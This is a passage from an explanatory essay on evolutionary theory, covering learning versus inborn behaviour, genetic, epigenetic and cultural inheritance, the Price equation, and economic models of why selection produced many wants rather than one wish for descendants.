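The right arrangement in the simulation never changes, so a brain with the correct connections built in does better than one that has to learn them. Learning has a more lasting advantage when conditions vary. Suppose there are two plants, and which one is edible alternates each generation. Animals born to eat one of them leave two offspring each when it is edible and 0.4 when it isn't, while animals that learn which plant to eat always leave 1.5. Over two generations, the first group shrinks to 0.8 times its original size, while the learners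 grow to 2.25 times theirs. If the edible plant never changed, the animals born to eat it would leave more offspring than the learners.

### Flexible people

Human ancestors lived in many different conditions, and no fixed routine could have worked for both hunting seals and finding tubers. General learning and planning most likely evolved because people who could work out how to get food, avoid danger or keep a child alive in the conditions they faced left more descendants. The benefit must have been large, because an adult's brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. People also learned a great deal from one another, as the next section discusses.

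An ability this general also works for other purposes. A hunter who can imagine what an antelope will do next can use the same ability to play chess. A couple who understand how conception works can use this knowledge to have a child or to avoid having one. Selection could still favour the ability if it raised fitness on average. Suppose nine in ten people with the ability have, on average, half a surviving child more than they would have had without it, while the tenth becomes absorbed in something else and has two fewer. The average gain is a quarter of a child per person, so alleles for the ability spread.

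Selection for the ability to adapt is different from selection for a wish to have more children. Learning and planning are ways of reaching a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else. Hinton and Nowlan note that learning can help their organisms only if they can already recognise the right arrangement when they find it. People also need some sign that they have succeeded, such as the end of hunger or a baby that stops crying. The number of one's descendants would be a poor sign to learn from. A mother can tell within the hour whether a new way of calming her baby works, but she would have to wait decades to count her grandchildren.

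Flexibility doesn't imply a hidden long-term plan, because selection can't act on benefits that haven't happened yet. The alleles that helped a childless astronomer enter her field are common because of what their carriers did in the past. Her discoveries may one day allow humans to settle other planets and become far more numerous, but that wouldn't mean she was serving evolution's purposes. Similarly, the *E. coli* that eventually won were losing ground at generation 500, and their later success did nothing to protect them at the time.

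## Do only genes count, or also epigenetic marks and culture?

The childless astronomer leaves few copies of her alleles, but her discoveries may survive in the minds of thousands of people. If culture counts as inheritance, someone could argue that people do pursue what selection favours, as long as we describe it as "genetic-epigenetic-memetic survival". This means the joint survival of a person's genes, the chemical marks that control how active those genes are, and the person's memes, which are beliefs, songs and practices that people copy from one another.

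### What survives when a gene survives

The word "gene" can mean a stretch of DNA (a molecular gene) or an inherited difference (a Mendelian gene). Selection acts on genes in the second sense. Gregor Mendel followed one such difference, between purple-flowered and white-flowered peas, in the 1850s and 1860s, long before anyone knew what DNA did.

If evolution selected for the number of DNA molecules, animals would stockpile DNA, which takes few resources to make compared with the rest of a body. But human red blood cells expel their nucleus, and most of their DNA with it, as they mature. Since more than four-fifths of the cells in a human body are red blood cells, an allele that kept the nuclei in place would multiply its copies in each body several times over. Those copies would die with the body, however. If the nuclei also left less room for the protein that carries oxygen, people with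 the allele would probably have fewer surviving children, and it would become rarer.

Some pieces of DNA do gain by multiplying. One family, called Alu, has about a million copies in the human genome and makes up roughly a tenth of it. These pieces can insert new copies of themselves elsewhere in the genome. When this happens in the cells that produce eggs and sperm, more of a parent's children inherit a copy. New copies in skin or liver cells bring no such gain, because children don't inherit them.

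A difference between organisms survives by recurring from parent to offspring, and DNA matters because it carries such differences so reliably. *The Price Equation and Extended Inheritance* points out that Fisher, Wright and others built the theory of selection without detailed knowledge of the hereditary material. They only had to assume that offspring inherit from their parents whatever affects their traits and fitness. In principle, something other than DNA could carry that inheritance. The biologists Eva Jablonka and Marion Lamb list four systems of inheritance: genetic, epigenetic, behavioural (learning from others) and symbolic, which includes language. In one example of behavioural inheritance, bumblebees that feed on flowers with a hole bitten in the base start robbing nectar that way themselves.

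### Epigenetic inheritance

A liver cell and a nerve cell in the same body have the same DNA but use different parts of it. Small chemical tags called methyl groups attach to the DNA and often silence a gene. Other tags attach to histones, the proteins that DNA winds around, and make a gene easier or harder to read. Short RNA molecules can also switch genes off. When a liver cell divides, it passes on enough of these tags and molecules to produce two liver cells. Epigenetic inheritance between generations also requires them to pass through the egg or sperm.

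In plants, epigenetic marks sometimes count too. In the 1740s Linnaeus described a form of toadflax whose flowers are symmetrical all the way round instead of having the usual upper and lower lip. In 1999 Pilar Cubas, Coral Vincent and Enrico Coen found that a gene controlling the flower's shape was heavily methylated and silent in these plants, and that the plants could pass this state on to their offspring. Some branches lost the methylation and grew ordinary flowers again.

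Worms also provide good evidence, mostly involving RNA. *Caenorhabditis Elegans as a Model for Environmental Epigenetics* highlights experiments by Coleen Murphy's laboratory in which worms learned to avoid a harmful bacterium and their descendants avoided it too, for four generations. This result is contested. Craig Hunter's laboratory found the effect in the worms' offspring but not in later generations, while another group reported it in the grandchildren as well. Other effects of RNA in worms, such as the silencing of particular genes over several generations, are better established.

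Mammals erase most epigenetic marks twice, once when eggs and sperm form and again in the early embryo. *Epigenetic regulation in early embryogenesis* calls this erasure the major obstacle to epigenetic inheritance in mammals, but notes that some regions of the mouse genome resist it. The classic example is a strain of genetically identical mice whose coats range from yellow to brown depending on how methylated one piece of DNA is. Pups tend to have coats like their mother's, though the match is far from perfect.

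To show that an epigenetic mark lasts across generations, researchers have to find it in descendants who were never exposed to whatever caused it. As *Epigenetic Echoes* explains, if a woman goes hungry while pregnant with a daughter, the hunger also affects the daughter and the cells that will become the daughter's eggs. The woman's grandchildren develop from those eggs, so her great-grandchildren are the first unexposed generation. If a man is exposed before conception, the first unexposed generation is his grandchildren.

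By this standard there is little good evidence in humans. *The Evolutionary Misfit* lists studies of the Dutch famine of 1944–45, of Holocaust survivors' children and of Syrian refugees, but says findings in humans often concern only the directly exposed generations. *From Genetic Determinism to Epigenetic Regulation* is more hopeful about the Syrian study, by Connie Mulligan and colleagues, because it covers three generations. Mulligan's team compared families in which a grandmother had been pregnant during the 1982 attack on Hama with families who had left Syria earlier, and found differences in methylation at 14 places in the grandchildren's DNA. But those grandchildren descend from egg or sperm cells that were already forming during the attack, so they count as directly exposed. Families also share genes, poverty and ways of bringing up children, and any of these could produce the same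 marks again in each generation.

Even if offspring do inherit some epigenetic marks, the marks may not last long enough for selection to produce much adaptation from them. Without selection, a mark that 90% of offspring inherit remains in 35% of a lineage after ten generations, and a mark that 50% inherit remains in about 0.1%. By comparison, a given letter of human DNA has around a one in a hundred million chance of mutating in one generation.

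Short-lived marks can still change what happens to genes. Day and Bonduriansky (2011), in *A Unified Approach to the Evolutionary Consequences of Genetic and Nongenetic Inheritance*, model a useful new allele at a place in the genome where cells normally silence genes by methylation. The allele starts out active, and offspring inherit the active state with some probability. The outcome depends on that probability multiplied by the expected fitness of a rare carrier whose allele is active. If the fitness is 1.5 and the probability is 90%, the product is 1.35. Because this is more than 1, the allele spreads to the whole population, although some individuals in each generation have it silenced. If the probability is 65%, the product is just below 1. The allele then becomes more common for a while, but methylation eventually silences every copy, so the DNA variant survives without producing the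 trait.

In another of their models, RNA can produce the reverse. Parents pass on RNA made from a useful allele even to offspring that don't inherit the allele. If this RNA inheritance is nearly perfect, the useful trait spreads quickly and the allele follows much later. In a variant of the model, the allele can even disappear by chance after it has started the trait's spread, and the population still keeps much of the change.

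### From memes to gene–culture models

Culture is a much more important second channel of inheritance in humans than epigenetic marks. Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), and his examples included tunes, catchphrases, fashions and ways of making pots. A tune that people enjoy humming spreads whether or not humming it helps them have children. Dawkins also observed that a gene for celibacy would normally die out, while a meme for celibacy could spread if celibate priests used their time and influence to recruit boys to the priesthood.

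The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade its members to have sex, grew from a handful of immigrants to America in 1774 to several thousand people in the mid-nineteenth century. They grew entirely by converting people and taking in orphans. When converts stopped coming, the sect dwindled, and only a few Shakers are left.

Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman, and later Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, built mathematical models of how culture spreads. Boyd and Richerson's *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985) doesn't require memes to be distinct units that people copy exactly. Learners may adopt a blend of what several people do, and may then improve on it. They may also prefer what most people do, what successful people do, or what seems to work. Boyd and Richerson call their theory dual inheritance, because people inherit genes from their parents and culture from anyone they learn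 from.

*Symbiote transmission and maintenance of extra-genomic associations* notes that how a trait evolves can depend critically on whether it passes from parent to offspring or between unrelated individuals. A custom that leaves people with fewer surviving children than everyone else can't spread for long if children learn it only from their parents, but it can if people pick it up from friends or teachers.

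When culture passes from parent to child, it is easy to mistake for genetic inheritance, because both make relatives resemble each other. *Genes, culture, and scientific racism* reports that standard estimates attribute 50–80% of the variation in IQ to genes, while models that account for what parents teach attribute 29–42%.

The two channels also affect each other, and in the case of milk drinking they end up favouring the same outcome. Most mammals stop producing lactase, the enzyme that digests milk sugar, after weaning. In populations that began to use cow's milk thousands of years ago, an allele spread that keeps people producing it for life. Day and Bonduriansky model a simplified case in which the allele and dairying are each a handicap alone but an advantage together. Whether the combination can spread depends partly on how people learn. With the costs assumed in the model, if half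 of people work out for themselves which diet suits them and nobody simply copies a parent, the combination needs only a quarter of the advantage it would need if every child copied a parent.

### A belief that costs its carriers children

A belief can spread even if it lowers its carriers' fertility. Suppose that people without a certain belief leave one adult child each, while carriers leave 0.6, perhaps because they spend years travelling to preach it. The carriers' children adopt the belief, and each carrier also converts 0.7 outsiders. While the belief is rare, each carrier is replaced by 1.3 carriers in the next generation, so the belief grows by 30% a generation although its carriers have 40% fewer children.

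As it spreads, there are fewer outsiders left to convert. If conversions fall in proportion, and 100 people in a population of 10,000 hold the belief at the start, the numbers develop like this:

| Generation | Population | Carriers | Carriers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 5 | 9,645 | 354 | 4% |
| 10 | 8,451 | 1,098 | 13% |
| 15 | 5,319 | 2,160 | 41% |
| 20 | 1,379 | 1,168 | 85% |

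The number of carriers stops growing once they make up about 43% of the population, because each then converts only 0.4 outsiders, just enough to make up for their shortfall in children. Their share keeps rising because the number of outsiders falls even faster. By generation 20, most people hold the belief and the population has shrunk by 86%.

Now suppose that a rare allele stops its carriers from being persuaded by the preaching. Carriers leave one child each, while the average in generation 15 is 0.84, so the allele spreads. Selection on genes therefore acts against the belief even while the belief is taking over.

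### One equation for every channel

Some biologists and philosophers think that a single framework can cover all this. The version of Price's equation that Grafen uses leaves out a second term, which is zero when offspring are faithful copies of their parents. With that term included, and with z standing for any trait, the equation is

w̄ × (change in average z) = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

where w is again an individual's number of offspring, and Δz is the difference between those offspring and the individual itself. The covariance is still the part due to selection. The new term, the average of w × Δz, is whatever happens to the trait on its way to the next generation, such as forgetting, conversion or the loss of a methyl group. The equation holds whatever z is made of. *Price's equation made clear* relates that Price himself extended it beyond genetics to every form of evolutionary change.

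Day and Bonduriansky write one such equation for the genetic part of a trait and another for the non-genetic part. Both equations use the same w, a count of surviving individuals, so w is the best candidate for a common measure.

When 10% of people hold the belief, the average number of adult children is 0.96. The covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × (0.6 − 1), or −0.036. It is negative because believers have fewer children. Conversions add 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.063. The sum is 0.027, and dividing by 0.96 gives a rise of 2.8 percentage points. On this account, selection acts against the belief, which spreads because some people don't take after their parents.

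But we could count cultural offspring instead. A carrier then has 1.23 (0.6 children plus 0.63 converts), and an outsider has 0.93, because carriers have converted some of the outsiders' children. The covariance is now 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.3, or +0.027, and transmission adds no change. The belief still rises by 2.8 points, but selection now favours it and accounts for the whole rise.

Both calculations are correct, but they differ in who counts as a parent, which the equation doesn't specify. *The Price Equation and Extended Inheritance* counts only biological parents, which makes comparison with ordinary genetics easier, but acknowledges an alternative by Benjamin Kerr and Peter Godfrey-Smith in which a parent is whoever a trait came from. Borgstede (2025), in *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings*, allows one individual to be another's parent to a degree, so an aunt who taught a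 child half her songs could count as partly her parent.

The equation's generality is therefore weak support for the idea that all the channels serve one end. In *Towards a Pricean foundation for cultural evolutionary theory*, Baravalle and Luque defend it as the right formal basis for theories of culture but grant that it has no definite empirical content. The same equation can describe both genetic and cultural change, but it doesn't provide a way to weigh success in one against success in the other.

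### Do the channels share a currency?

Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, notes that two systems of inheritance would mean two distinct fitnesses. To combine them, we would need an exchange rate. Inclusive fitness uses relatedness, which makes a niece count for half as much as a daughter. If a convert counts for v children, the preacher's total is 0.6 + 0.7v, which exceeds an outsider's single child when v is above four-sevenths. To measure the spread of the belief, we would set v to 1, and to measure the spread of the preacher's alleles, we would set it to 0, since converting a stranger copies none of them. Any value in between would measure neither.

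Biologists who argue for a broader view of inheritance sometimes combine its genetic and non-genetic channels. *Why an extended evolutionary synthesis is necessary* describes models of "inclusive inheritance" that unify the two kinds of heritability. But heritability measures how far differences between parents reappear in their offspring. Genes and upbringing may each account for a share of the differences in how devout people are, and these shares can be added up, but the total doesn't measure whether a preacher has had more evolutionary success than a father of five.

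Nettle also doubts that culture is literally a system of inheritance. Cells copy DNA without regard to its content, whereas a person who learns a song hears it, makes sense of it and later produces her own version. He simulated twenty generations of a thousand singers, each of whom learned from five singers in the previous generation. In one simulation, learners preferred teachers with simple songs, and songs became simpler. In another, they chose teachers at random but forgot some of the harder passages, and songs also became simpler. In a third, learners preferred teachers with complicated songs, so cultural selection favoured complexity, but they forgot so much that songs still became simpler.

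This is a problem for the idea that culture might maximise "memetic survival". The virtuosos had the most pupils and therefore the highest cultural fitness, but after twenty generations nobody sang anything like their songs. Lewens (2024) similarly argues in *Cultural Selection* that well-adapted practices can arise without cultural selection.

The problem is more serious for some examples than for others. In *Hanging On To The Edges*, Nettle (2017) says that cultural cases resemble genetic inheritance to very different degrees, which he sees as the real obstacle to a unified Darwinian theory of culture. A prayer that children learn word for word is fairly like an allele, but a style of cooking is much less so. El Mouden, André and colleagues are more optimistic. In *Cultural transmission and the evolution of human behaviour*, they use the Price equation to define fitness, relatedness and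 altruism for culture. If they succeed, culture will have a well-defined fitness of its own, but that still wouldn't provide a way to convert between cultural and genetic fitness.

### What the history of selection leaves open

The objection that Alex Turner (TurnTrout) made to the silicon children in Soares's essay also applies to culture. Turner argues that there is an identifiability problem, because the record of past selection fits equally well whether what counted was the spread of genomes or of any relevant information pattern that makes up the organism. If so, we can't learn from the past which kind of survival has been selected for. Similarly, a clerk who has earned a bonus for every apple he sold, all of them red, can't tell from his pay slips whether he will earn one for a green apple.

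Five hundred years from now, the people of a valley might speak our language, sing our songs and honour us as their ancestors, but descend entirely from children whom our childless descendants adopted from elsewhere. We would have left nothing there if only genomes count, but a good deal if any pattern that made us up counts, because our language and songs were part of us. Other parts, such as our blood groups and the shape of our noses, would be gone, and nobody knows how much of the pattern has to survive for it to count.

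We have more evidence about the valley case than about the silicon case, however. No organism has ever moved its genome out of DNA, so selection has never treated the two readings differently there. But people have been adopting children and converting strangers for thousands of years. When celibate preachers won followers, their beliefs became more common and their alleles did not. A convert adds nothing to the spread of the preacher's alleles beyond any help he gives the preacher's relatives, and a child who loses the faith adds nothing to the spread of the parent's beliefs. We can therefore see what counts for genetic change and for cultural change, but the record contains no evidence of which one was the real objective.

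Soares accepts the general point and goes further. He says the question of whether evolution "wanted" us to have many descendants or many copies of our genome is ultimately nonsense, because evolution can't want anything.

Some people would be delighted to hear about the valley, but they would care which parts of the culture had survived. A grandmother who hoped people there would still speak her language and cook her recipes might be just as pleased to learn that they had forgotten her family's feuds and carried no trace of any epigenetic marks a famine had left on her DNA.

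## Why did selection give people many wants instead of one wish for descendants?

A grandmother who hopes that people will still be cooking her recipes in five hundred years also wants dinner, sleep, company and the respect of her neighbours. Most of these wants aren't about descendants. A single wish to leave as many descendants as possible looks like a simpler design. Someone with only that wish would still eat, even without a separate desire for food, if she knew that starving people don't leave descendants. She would also stop eating as soon as more food did nothing for her family.

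### Decisions that genes can't make

Richard Dawkins offered part of an answer in *The Selfish Gene*, where he compared genes to the programmer of a chess computer. The programmer can't choose moves during the game, so he can only prepare the computer beforehand with some specific knowledge and some hints about strategy. Genes, similarly, act too slowly to control an animal's behavior from moment to moment. They affect the body by controlling which proteins its cells make, and building a body this way takes months, while an animal that meets a leopard has about a second to react. According to the study guide LitCharts, Dawkins needed the comparison because, if genes are what evolves, he had to account for the brains that seem to run our lives.

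Dawkins's comparison with a chess computer explains why animals have brains that make decisions. But a programmer can still specify what counts as winning, and the comparison doesn't explain why people lack an equally simple goal.

The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides wrote in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992) that organisms are "best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". Selection can only preserve mechanisms that worked in the past, which people then inherit. It can't adjust one person's behaviour to suit her situation. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* gives taste buds as an example. If they maximised fitness, someone who ate too many calories and too few vitamins would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant.

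A chess computer plays to win by executing instructions, so a system can both execute and maximise. The difference shows when the game changes. In losing chess, a variant in which players try to get rid of their pieces, a program written for ordinary chess would keep guarding its queen, while a person who understood the new aim would give the queen away. Taste buds are like the program in that they keep favouring the same foods after the conditions they evolved in have changed.

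### Rewards came before planning

In *Thou Art Godshatter*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) asks why evolution didn't produce people who understand the aim of leaving descendants. He accepts that such people are possible in principle. They could be born knowing that fatty food usually helps them reproduce, and would stop eating it if they learned that it no longer did. They would have no use for condoms, except perhaps to space their children.

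His explanation is that animals were learning from rewards for millions of years before any of them could plan far ahead. A squirrel can't foresee that the fat it puts on in autumn will help it survive the winter and breed in spring. But if rich food tastes good, the squirrel only has to learn where to get more. The reward comes soon after the behaviour, even when its connection with reproduction is long and complicated.

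When human ancestors became able to reason about distant consequences, they used this ability to pursue what they already found rewarding. Evolution can't redesign a whole system at once, so it couldn't replace the old rewards with the goal of reproduction, as a human engineer might have done. Yudkowsky calls the resulting collection of wants "a thousand shards of desire".

This explains where the wants came from, but it is less clear why they lasted. Selection can also replace traits gradually, so a wish for descendants might have grown stronger over thousands of generations while the pleasures of food and company faded. Some economists have argued that such a change would have made people worse at reproducing.

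### What Nature knows and what the person knows

Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, ask why our utility function isn't simply the number of our offspring, adjusted for quality. In their model, a person chooses an action x, and her fitness y depends on x and on a feature of the world, σ, that nobody observes directly. Two clues, s and t, give information about σ. The first concerns things that stay constant over evolutionary time, such as fatty food being a rich source of energy. The second concerns local conditions, such as where the prey is today and how strong it looks.

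In the model, "Nature" means natural selection. Over many generations, the people whose wants best suited s left the most descendants. Rayo and Robson treat this as if Nature knew s and chose each person's utility function U. The person then learns t and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Their four scenarios differ in whether the person also knows s and whether her wants can change with t.

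| | Her wants can change with t | Her wants can't change with t |
|---|---|---|
| She knows s | She can want only offspring, or be an automaton | She can want only offspring |
| She doesn't know s | She can be an automaton | She needs offspring plus a liking |

If she knows both clues, U = y is enough, because she wants what selection favors and has all the relevant information. She doesn't need to understand anything if her wants can change with every detail of t. Her utility function can then give 1 to the best action in each situation and 0 to everything else, which makes her an automaton.

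Rayo and Robson think neither describes people. Nobody is born knowing that children do better if their parents' immune systems are compatible, yet a compatible mate seems to smell good. Wants change a little with circumstances, since a cold drink is more pleasant on a hot day, but a list of the right responses to every possible situation would be immense. A list of likings can be much shorter, even for simple choices. *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (Robson, 2001) compares specifying the right choice for every pair of options with giving each option a utility. By its formula, 100 foods make 4,950 pairs but need only 100 utilities.

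This leaves the scenario in which she doesn't know s and her wants can't change with t. For this case Rayo and Robson prove that the following utility function leads her to the best action:

U = y + α(x, s)

The extra term, α, is a liking for the action itself. She doesn't need to know s, because s has already set the strength of the liking. The proof assumes that an action has diminishing returns, that higher values of s and t are both evidence of a higher σ, and that a higher σ makes more of the action worthwhile.

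### A taste for honey

Suppose x is the amount of honey a woman gathers beyond the usual amount, and her fitness, compared with what the usual amount would give, is

y = σx − x²/2

Here σ is the value of the first extra unit, and the second term makes each further unit worth less. Let s be how good honey is for human bodies and t how short she is of other food this season. These two clues are independent, and each averages 0. Suppose σ equals (s + t)/2 plus noise that averages 0.

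If s is 4 and t is 2, the best estimate of σ is 3. Her expected fitness is then 3x − x²/2, which reaches its maximum of 4.5 at x = 3. But if she wants only offspring and doesn't know s, her best guess for s is its average, 0. She then estimates σ as 1 and gathers one unit, for an expected fitness of 2.5.

Now suppose she also has a liking for honey of α = sx/2, which is 2x when s is 4. She still thinks that σ is 1, so she maximises x − x²/2 + 2x = 3x − x²/2 and gathers three units, which is the best amount. She knows no more about nutrition than before, but her enjoyment of each unit exactly makes up for how much she underestimates its value. The same liking works in other seasons. If t is 0, she gathers two units, which is again the best amount.

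So the strength of a liking depends on what the person doesn't know about a thing's effects, not on how important the thing is. If she knew what honey did for her, the best liking for it would be zero, however good it was. In the 2013 version of *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, Rayo and Robson therefore reject the common view that we desire things in proportion to how much they contribute to fitness.

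They illustrate the difference with a hike across Baffin Island. Rivers are the greater danger overall, because a hiker has to cross so many, but hikers worry more about polar bears. People rarely have a good reason to approach a large carnivore, and selection has had a long time to produce a fear of them. A hiker often does have a good reason to cross a river, and whether she should depends on things she can see and her ancestors couldn't.

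The liking does harm if conditions change faster than selection can adjust it. Suppose the true s falls to 0 while the woman's liking stays at 2x. She still gathers three units, but the expected σ is now 1, so her fitness is 3 − 4.5, or −1.5. A woman who wanted only offspring would gather one unit and have a fitness of 0.5. A smaller change would do less damage, and the old liking is still better than none as long as s stays above 2.

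The model explains why a wish for offspring would not be enough by itself, but it leaves open whether people need one. Because the formula includes y, it describes people with a strong wish for offspring along with their other wants. Rayo and Robson point out that utility can also be split up in other ways, since y itself depends on x and σ. A woman with suitable feelings about sweetness, hunger and bee stings could make the same choices without thinking about offspring.

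### Tastes that correct mistakes

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, start from a different human weakness. The person in their model gets clues about everything that matters, but she uses the same rule to turn every clue into a belief, even though some clues are much more reliable than others. She has to accept or reject an option, such as a meal that is risky to obtain. If she judged the odds correctly, she would do best by caring only about success, meaning surviving long enough to reproduce. If she misjudges them, a liking for eating can improve her choices.

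In one of Samuelson and Swinkels's examples, the chance of success if she eats could be anything from 0 to 1, and she can judge it exactly. If she goes without, the chance is one-third, but she perceives it as a random number between 0 and 1. By choosing whichever option looks better, she succeeds half the time. They calculate that the best liking for eating is worth as much to her as a one-third chance of success. With this liking she succeeds about 52.5% of the time, compared with 55.6% if she knew the true odds. This liking removes only part of the error, whereas the taste for honey removed all of it. People could therefore have had the best possible wants for their ancestral environment and still have made systematic mistakes there.

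A liking changes what someone does only when she is close to undecided, so selection shapes likings to correct the errors she makes in those cases rather than her average error. She also doesn't need to like things whose benefits she understands. If she enjoys sex and knows that courtship leads to it, she doesn't have to enjoy courtship.

The model can also explain temptation. A hunter may judge well whether a trip is too dangerous today, but she is a poor judge of whether there will be a famine next year. She would do better to trust her judgement about hunting but largely ignore it when there is already a steak in front of her. A desire that grows stronger when food is within reach has this effect. In another of the examples, eating is worth the same on average in two situations, but the best push towards eating is three times as strong in the one where the person's information is less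 useful. So a dieter who keeps cashews out of sight may be dealing with a desire that once helped people survive rather than a fault in their design.

Fear can be explained in a similar way. Samuelson and Swinkels imagine a snake-infested swamp where each crossing carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite, and a poisonous mushroom that kills 2 in 1,000 people who eat it and makes the rest ill. Eating the mushroom once is twice as dangerous as crossing the swamp once, but almost everyone who tries it survives and learns to avoid it. Someone who crosses the swamp usually notices nothing wrong and crosses again. After a thousand crossings, the chance that a snake has killed her is 63%, so it is useful to have a fear of snakes that persists even when somebody says the swamp is safe.

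Robson's explanation is about learning from experience. The number of one's descendants comes too late to learn from, as we have seen, and is also too small a sample. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, give an example with two ways of life. One leads to two offspring with probability two-thirds and to one offspring otherwise, and the other has these odds reversed. Someone who tries each once and then keeps to whichever gave her more offspring, tossing a coin if they tie, will choose the worse one a third of the time.

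Someone born with a taste for the better option always chooses it and has 1.67 offspring on average. The experimenter has 1.56, not counting those from the trials. If the two types start out equally common, people with the taste will outnumber experimenters about two to one after ten generations. The taste gives them the benefit of many ancestors' experience, which no individual could gather in one lifetime.

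*Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (Robson, 2001) uses a related model to show that people with the right utility function can adapt to unfamiliar gambles with a simple rule of thumb, without needing any beliefs about the probabilities.

### What the models assume

Rayo and Robson say that their model is a metaphor for the outcome of a long process of trial and error, which they don't model. They assume that selection arrived at the best utility function, but earlier sections gave reasons to doubt that it always does. Samuelson and Swinkels also assume that the success of a trait doesn't depend on how common it is, which rules out cases like the prisoner's dilemma. Neither model includes help between relatives. The person in Rayo and Robson's model has correct beliefs given what she can observe and maximises expected utility, although the Allais choices suggest that real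 people do so only approximately.

The more important gap is that the models assume a person can't be born knowing s. Rayo and Robson dismiss such inborn knowledge as unrealistic, and add that historical accident may explain why selection used likings instead of one of the other methods. Their theorem proves that a liking can substitute for knowledge of s, but to explain why people have the liking instead, we have to look at what genes can build.

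### What a genome can refer to

Samuelson and Swinkels argue that tastes are much easier to evolve than knowledge. If some people like carrots a little more than others do, selection will favor whichever level of liking leaves the most descendants, however complicated the connection between carrots and fitness is. To build in the reasons for eating carrots, mutations would have to produce, by trial and error, an accurate working knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on the body. Similarly, mutations can easily adjust the strength of sexual desire, but it would be far harder for them to produce someone who knows that about 2% of random sexual encounters lead to a birth.

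Samuelson and Swinkels estimate that basic grammar, of which people seem to have some inborn knowledge, would fill a couple of dozen pages. What scientists know about nutrition would fill thousands of pages, and would probably still be less useful than our tastes.

The same problem affects wants for things that people have to learn about. Sugar activates particular receptors on the tongue, and the nerves from these receptors lead to much the same places in everyone's brain, so a mutation can make sweetness more or less rewarding. But no sense organ detects descendants. A child learns what descendants are from family stories and watching people have babies, and the idea presumably depends on connections between brain cells that differ from person to person. To make the idea rewarding, a mutation would have to affect those connections and few others, though they don't exist yet when the brain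 first develops.

A genome can get round this by relying on cues. An animal can find the smell of a compatible mate pleasant without having any concept of an immune system. Learning can also supply part of the cue. Rayo and Robson cite experiments by Michael Cook and Susan Mineka in which monkeys with no inborn fear of snakes quickly learned it by watching a frightened monkey, but were much harder to teach to fear flowers. Evidently a genome can prepare an animal to learn to fear some kinds of things and not others.

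No gene could specify a particular baby, yet most parents come to love theirs more than almost anything else. Giving birth, holding the baby and looking after it every day were good enough cues of kinship, because in the past a baby someone cared for this way was nearly always a relative. Adoptive parents respond to many of the same cues.

So selection can attach a strong want to something a person has to learn about, but this is hard to do. That difficulty makes it less surprising that nobody is born with a wish for inclusive fitness, a concept nobody had until the twentieth century.

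### Why not grandchildren?

Our ancestors, however, could count their grandchildren and see that some families had more than others. The number of surviving grandchildren is also a much better guide to fitness than comfort or curiosity. If only the lack of a concept had stopped people from wanting to maximise their fitness, we should expect them to be obsessed with grandchildren. Many people do look forward to having a few, but a hundred doesn't appeal to them more than four. On most days, a wish for grandchildren influences them less than tiredness or their colleagues' opinions.

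Selection could have made the wish for descendants dominant only if several conditions held, and any of them could have failed. Some people had to want grandchildren strongly enough to plan for them, and those plans had to lead to more descendants than following their other wants would have. The strength of the wish also had to vary for genetic reasons, and the genes that strengthened it had to do little enough harm in other ways.

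The plans may often have been bad. It is very hard to work out whether a friendship made today will lead to more grandchildren in thirty years, and the time spent working it out could have gone into finding food. Some plans would have been harmful. Samuelson and Swinkels mention that pregnant women develop a distaste for certain foods, which scientists only recently found to contain toxins that can cross the placenta. A woman who cared only about her descendants might have eaten these foods anyway because she thought the baby needed them.

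This is a good reason for keeping the other wants, but it doesn't explain why selection didn't add a strong wish for grandchildren. Such a wish could have guided decisions whose consequences were clear, such as whether to have another child. Samuelson and Swinkels's point about courtship suggests that an additional want is useful only if it corrects mistakes that a person's existing wants and beliefs would cause. Before reliable contraception, people who enjoyed sex usually had babies, and people who loved their babies tried to keep them alive. If a wish for grandchildren would have changed few of their decisions, selection for it would have been weak.

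It's hard to say how few, since people in many societies have married late, avoided sex after a birth or abandoned newborn babies. Perhaps a stronger wish would have helped but mutations could not easily produce it. The objection does show that the missing concept of fitness is not the whole explanation. To choose between the remaining explanations, we would need to know how heritable the wish for grandchildren has been and whether people who felt it strongly had more of them.

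### Hanson's equivalence

The economist Robin Hanson agrees that people have a mess of habits and desires that they poorly understand. But he argues in *On Evolved Values* that selection should produce beliefs and values that together lead to roughly the same behaviour as accurate beliefs and a wish for more descendants than one's rivals. He limits this claim to the environments in which selection took place.

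The woman with a taste for honey fits his description. She underestimates honey's worth but enjoys it for its own sake, so she gathers as much as a woman who knows its worth and wants only offspring. We couldn't predict this from her beliefs alone or her wants alone. When the true s falls to 0, the woman who wants only offspring would cut back to one unit, while the woman with a taste for honey would still gather three.

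Hanson's limitation is therefore important. In *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (1990), Symons stresses that calling a trait an adaptation makes a claim about the past, including the particular conditions that lasted long enough for selection to produce it. In *The Past Explains the Present* (1990), Tooby and Cosmides add that organisms now behave adaptively, other than by chance, only because of past selection and because present conditions resemble past ones. If so, it can be true both that people execute adaptations and that their ancestors behaved much as if they wanted descendants.

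It is uncertain how closely people's many wants match a wish for descendants. Hanson says they match "roughly", and Samuelson and Swinkels's example shows that a person with the best available taste can still make mistakes. In Lehmann and colleagues' model, the goal that organisms seem to pursue depends on how far their young move away, which suggests that "more descendants than one's rivals" may be too simple a summary.

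Hanson also predicts, and finds it disturbing, that if evolution continues for long enough, our descendants will know that they simply value having more descendants. When conditions keep changing, selection has to readjust a fixed taste every time, while someone who understands the new conditions and wants descendants can adjust at once. Hanson sees only one way to prevent this outcome, which is to all but stop the changes that drive selection. That would take a government over the whole of civilisation, and he thinks it would not be worth it. Yudkowsky likewise allows that a billion more years of natural selection might produce true fitness maximisers.

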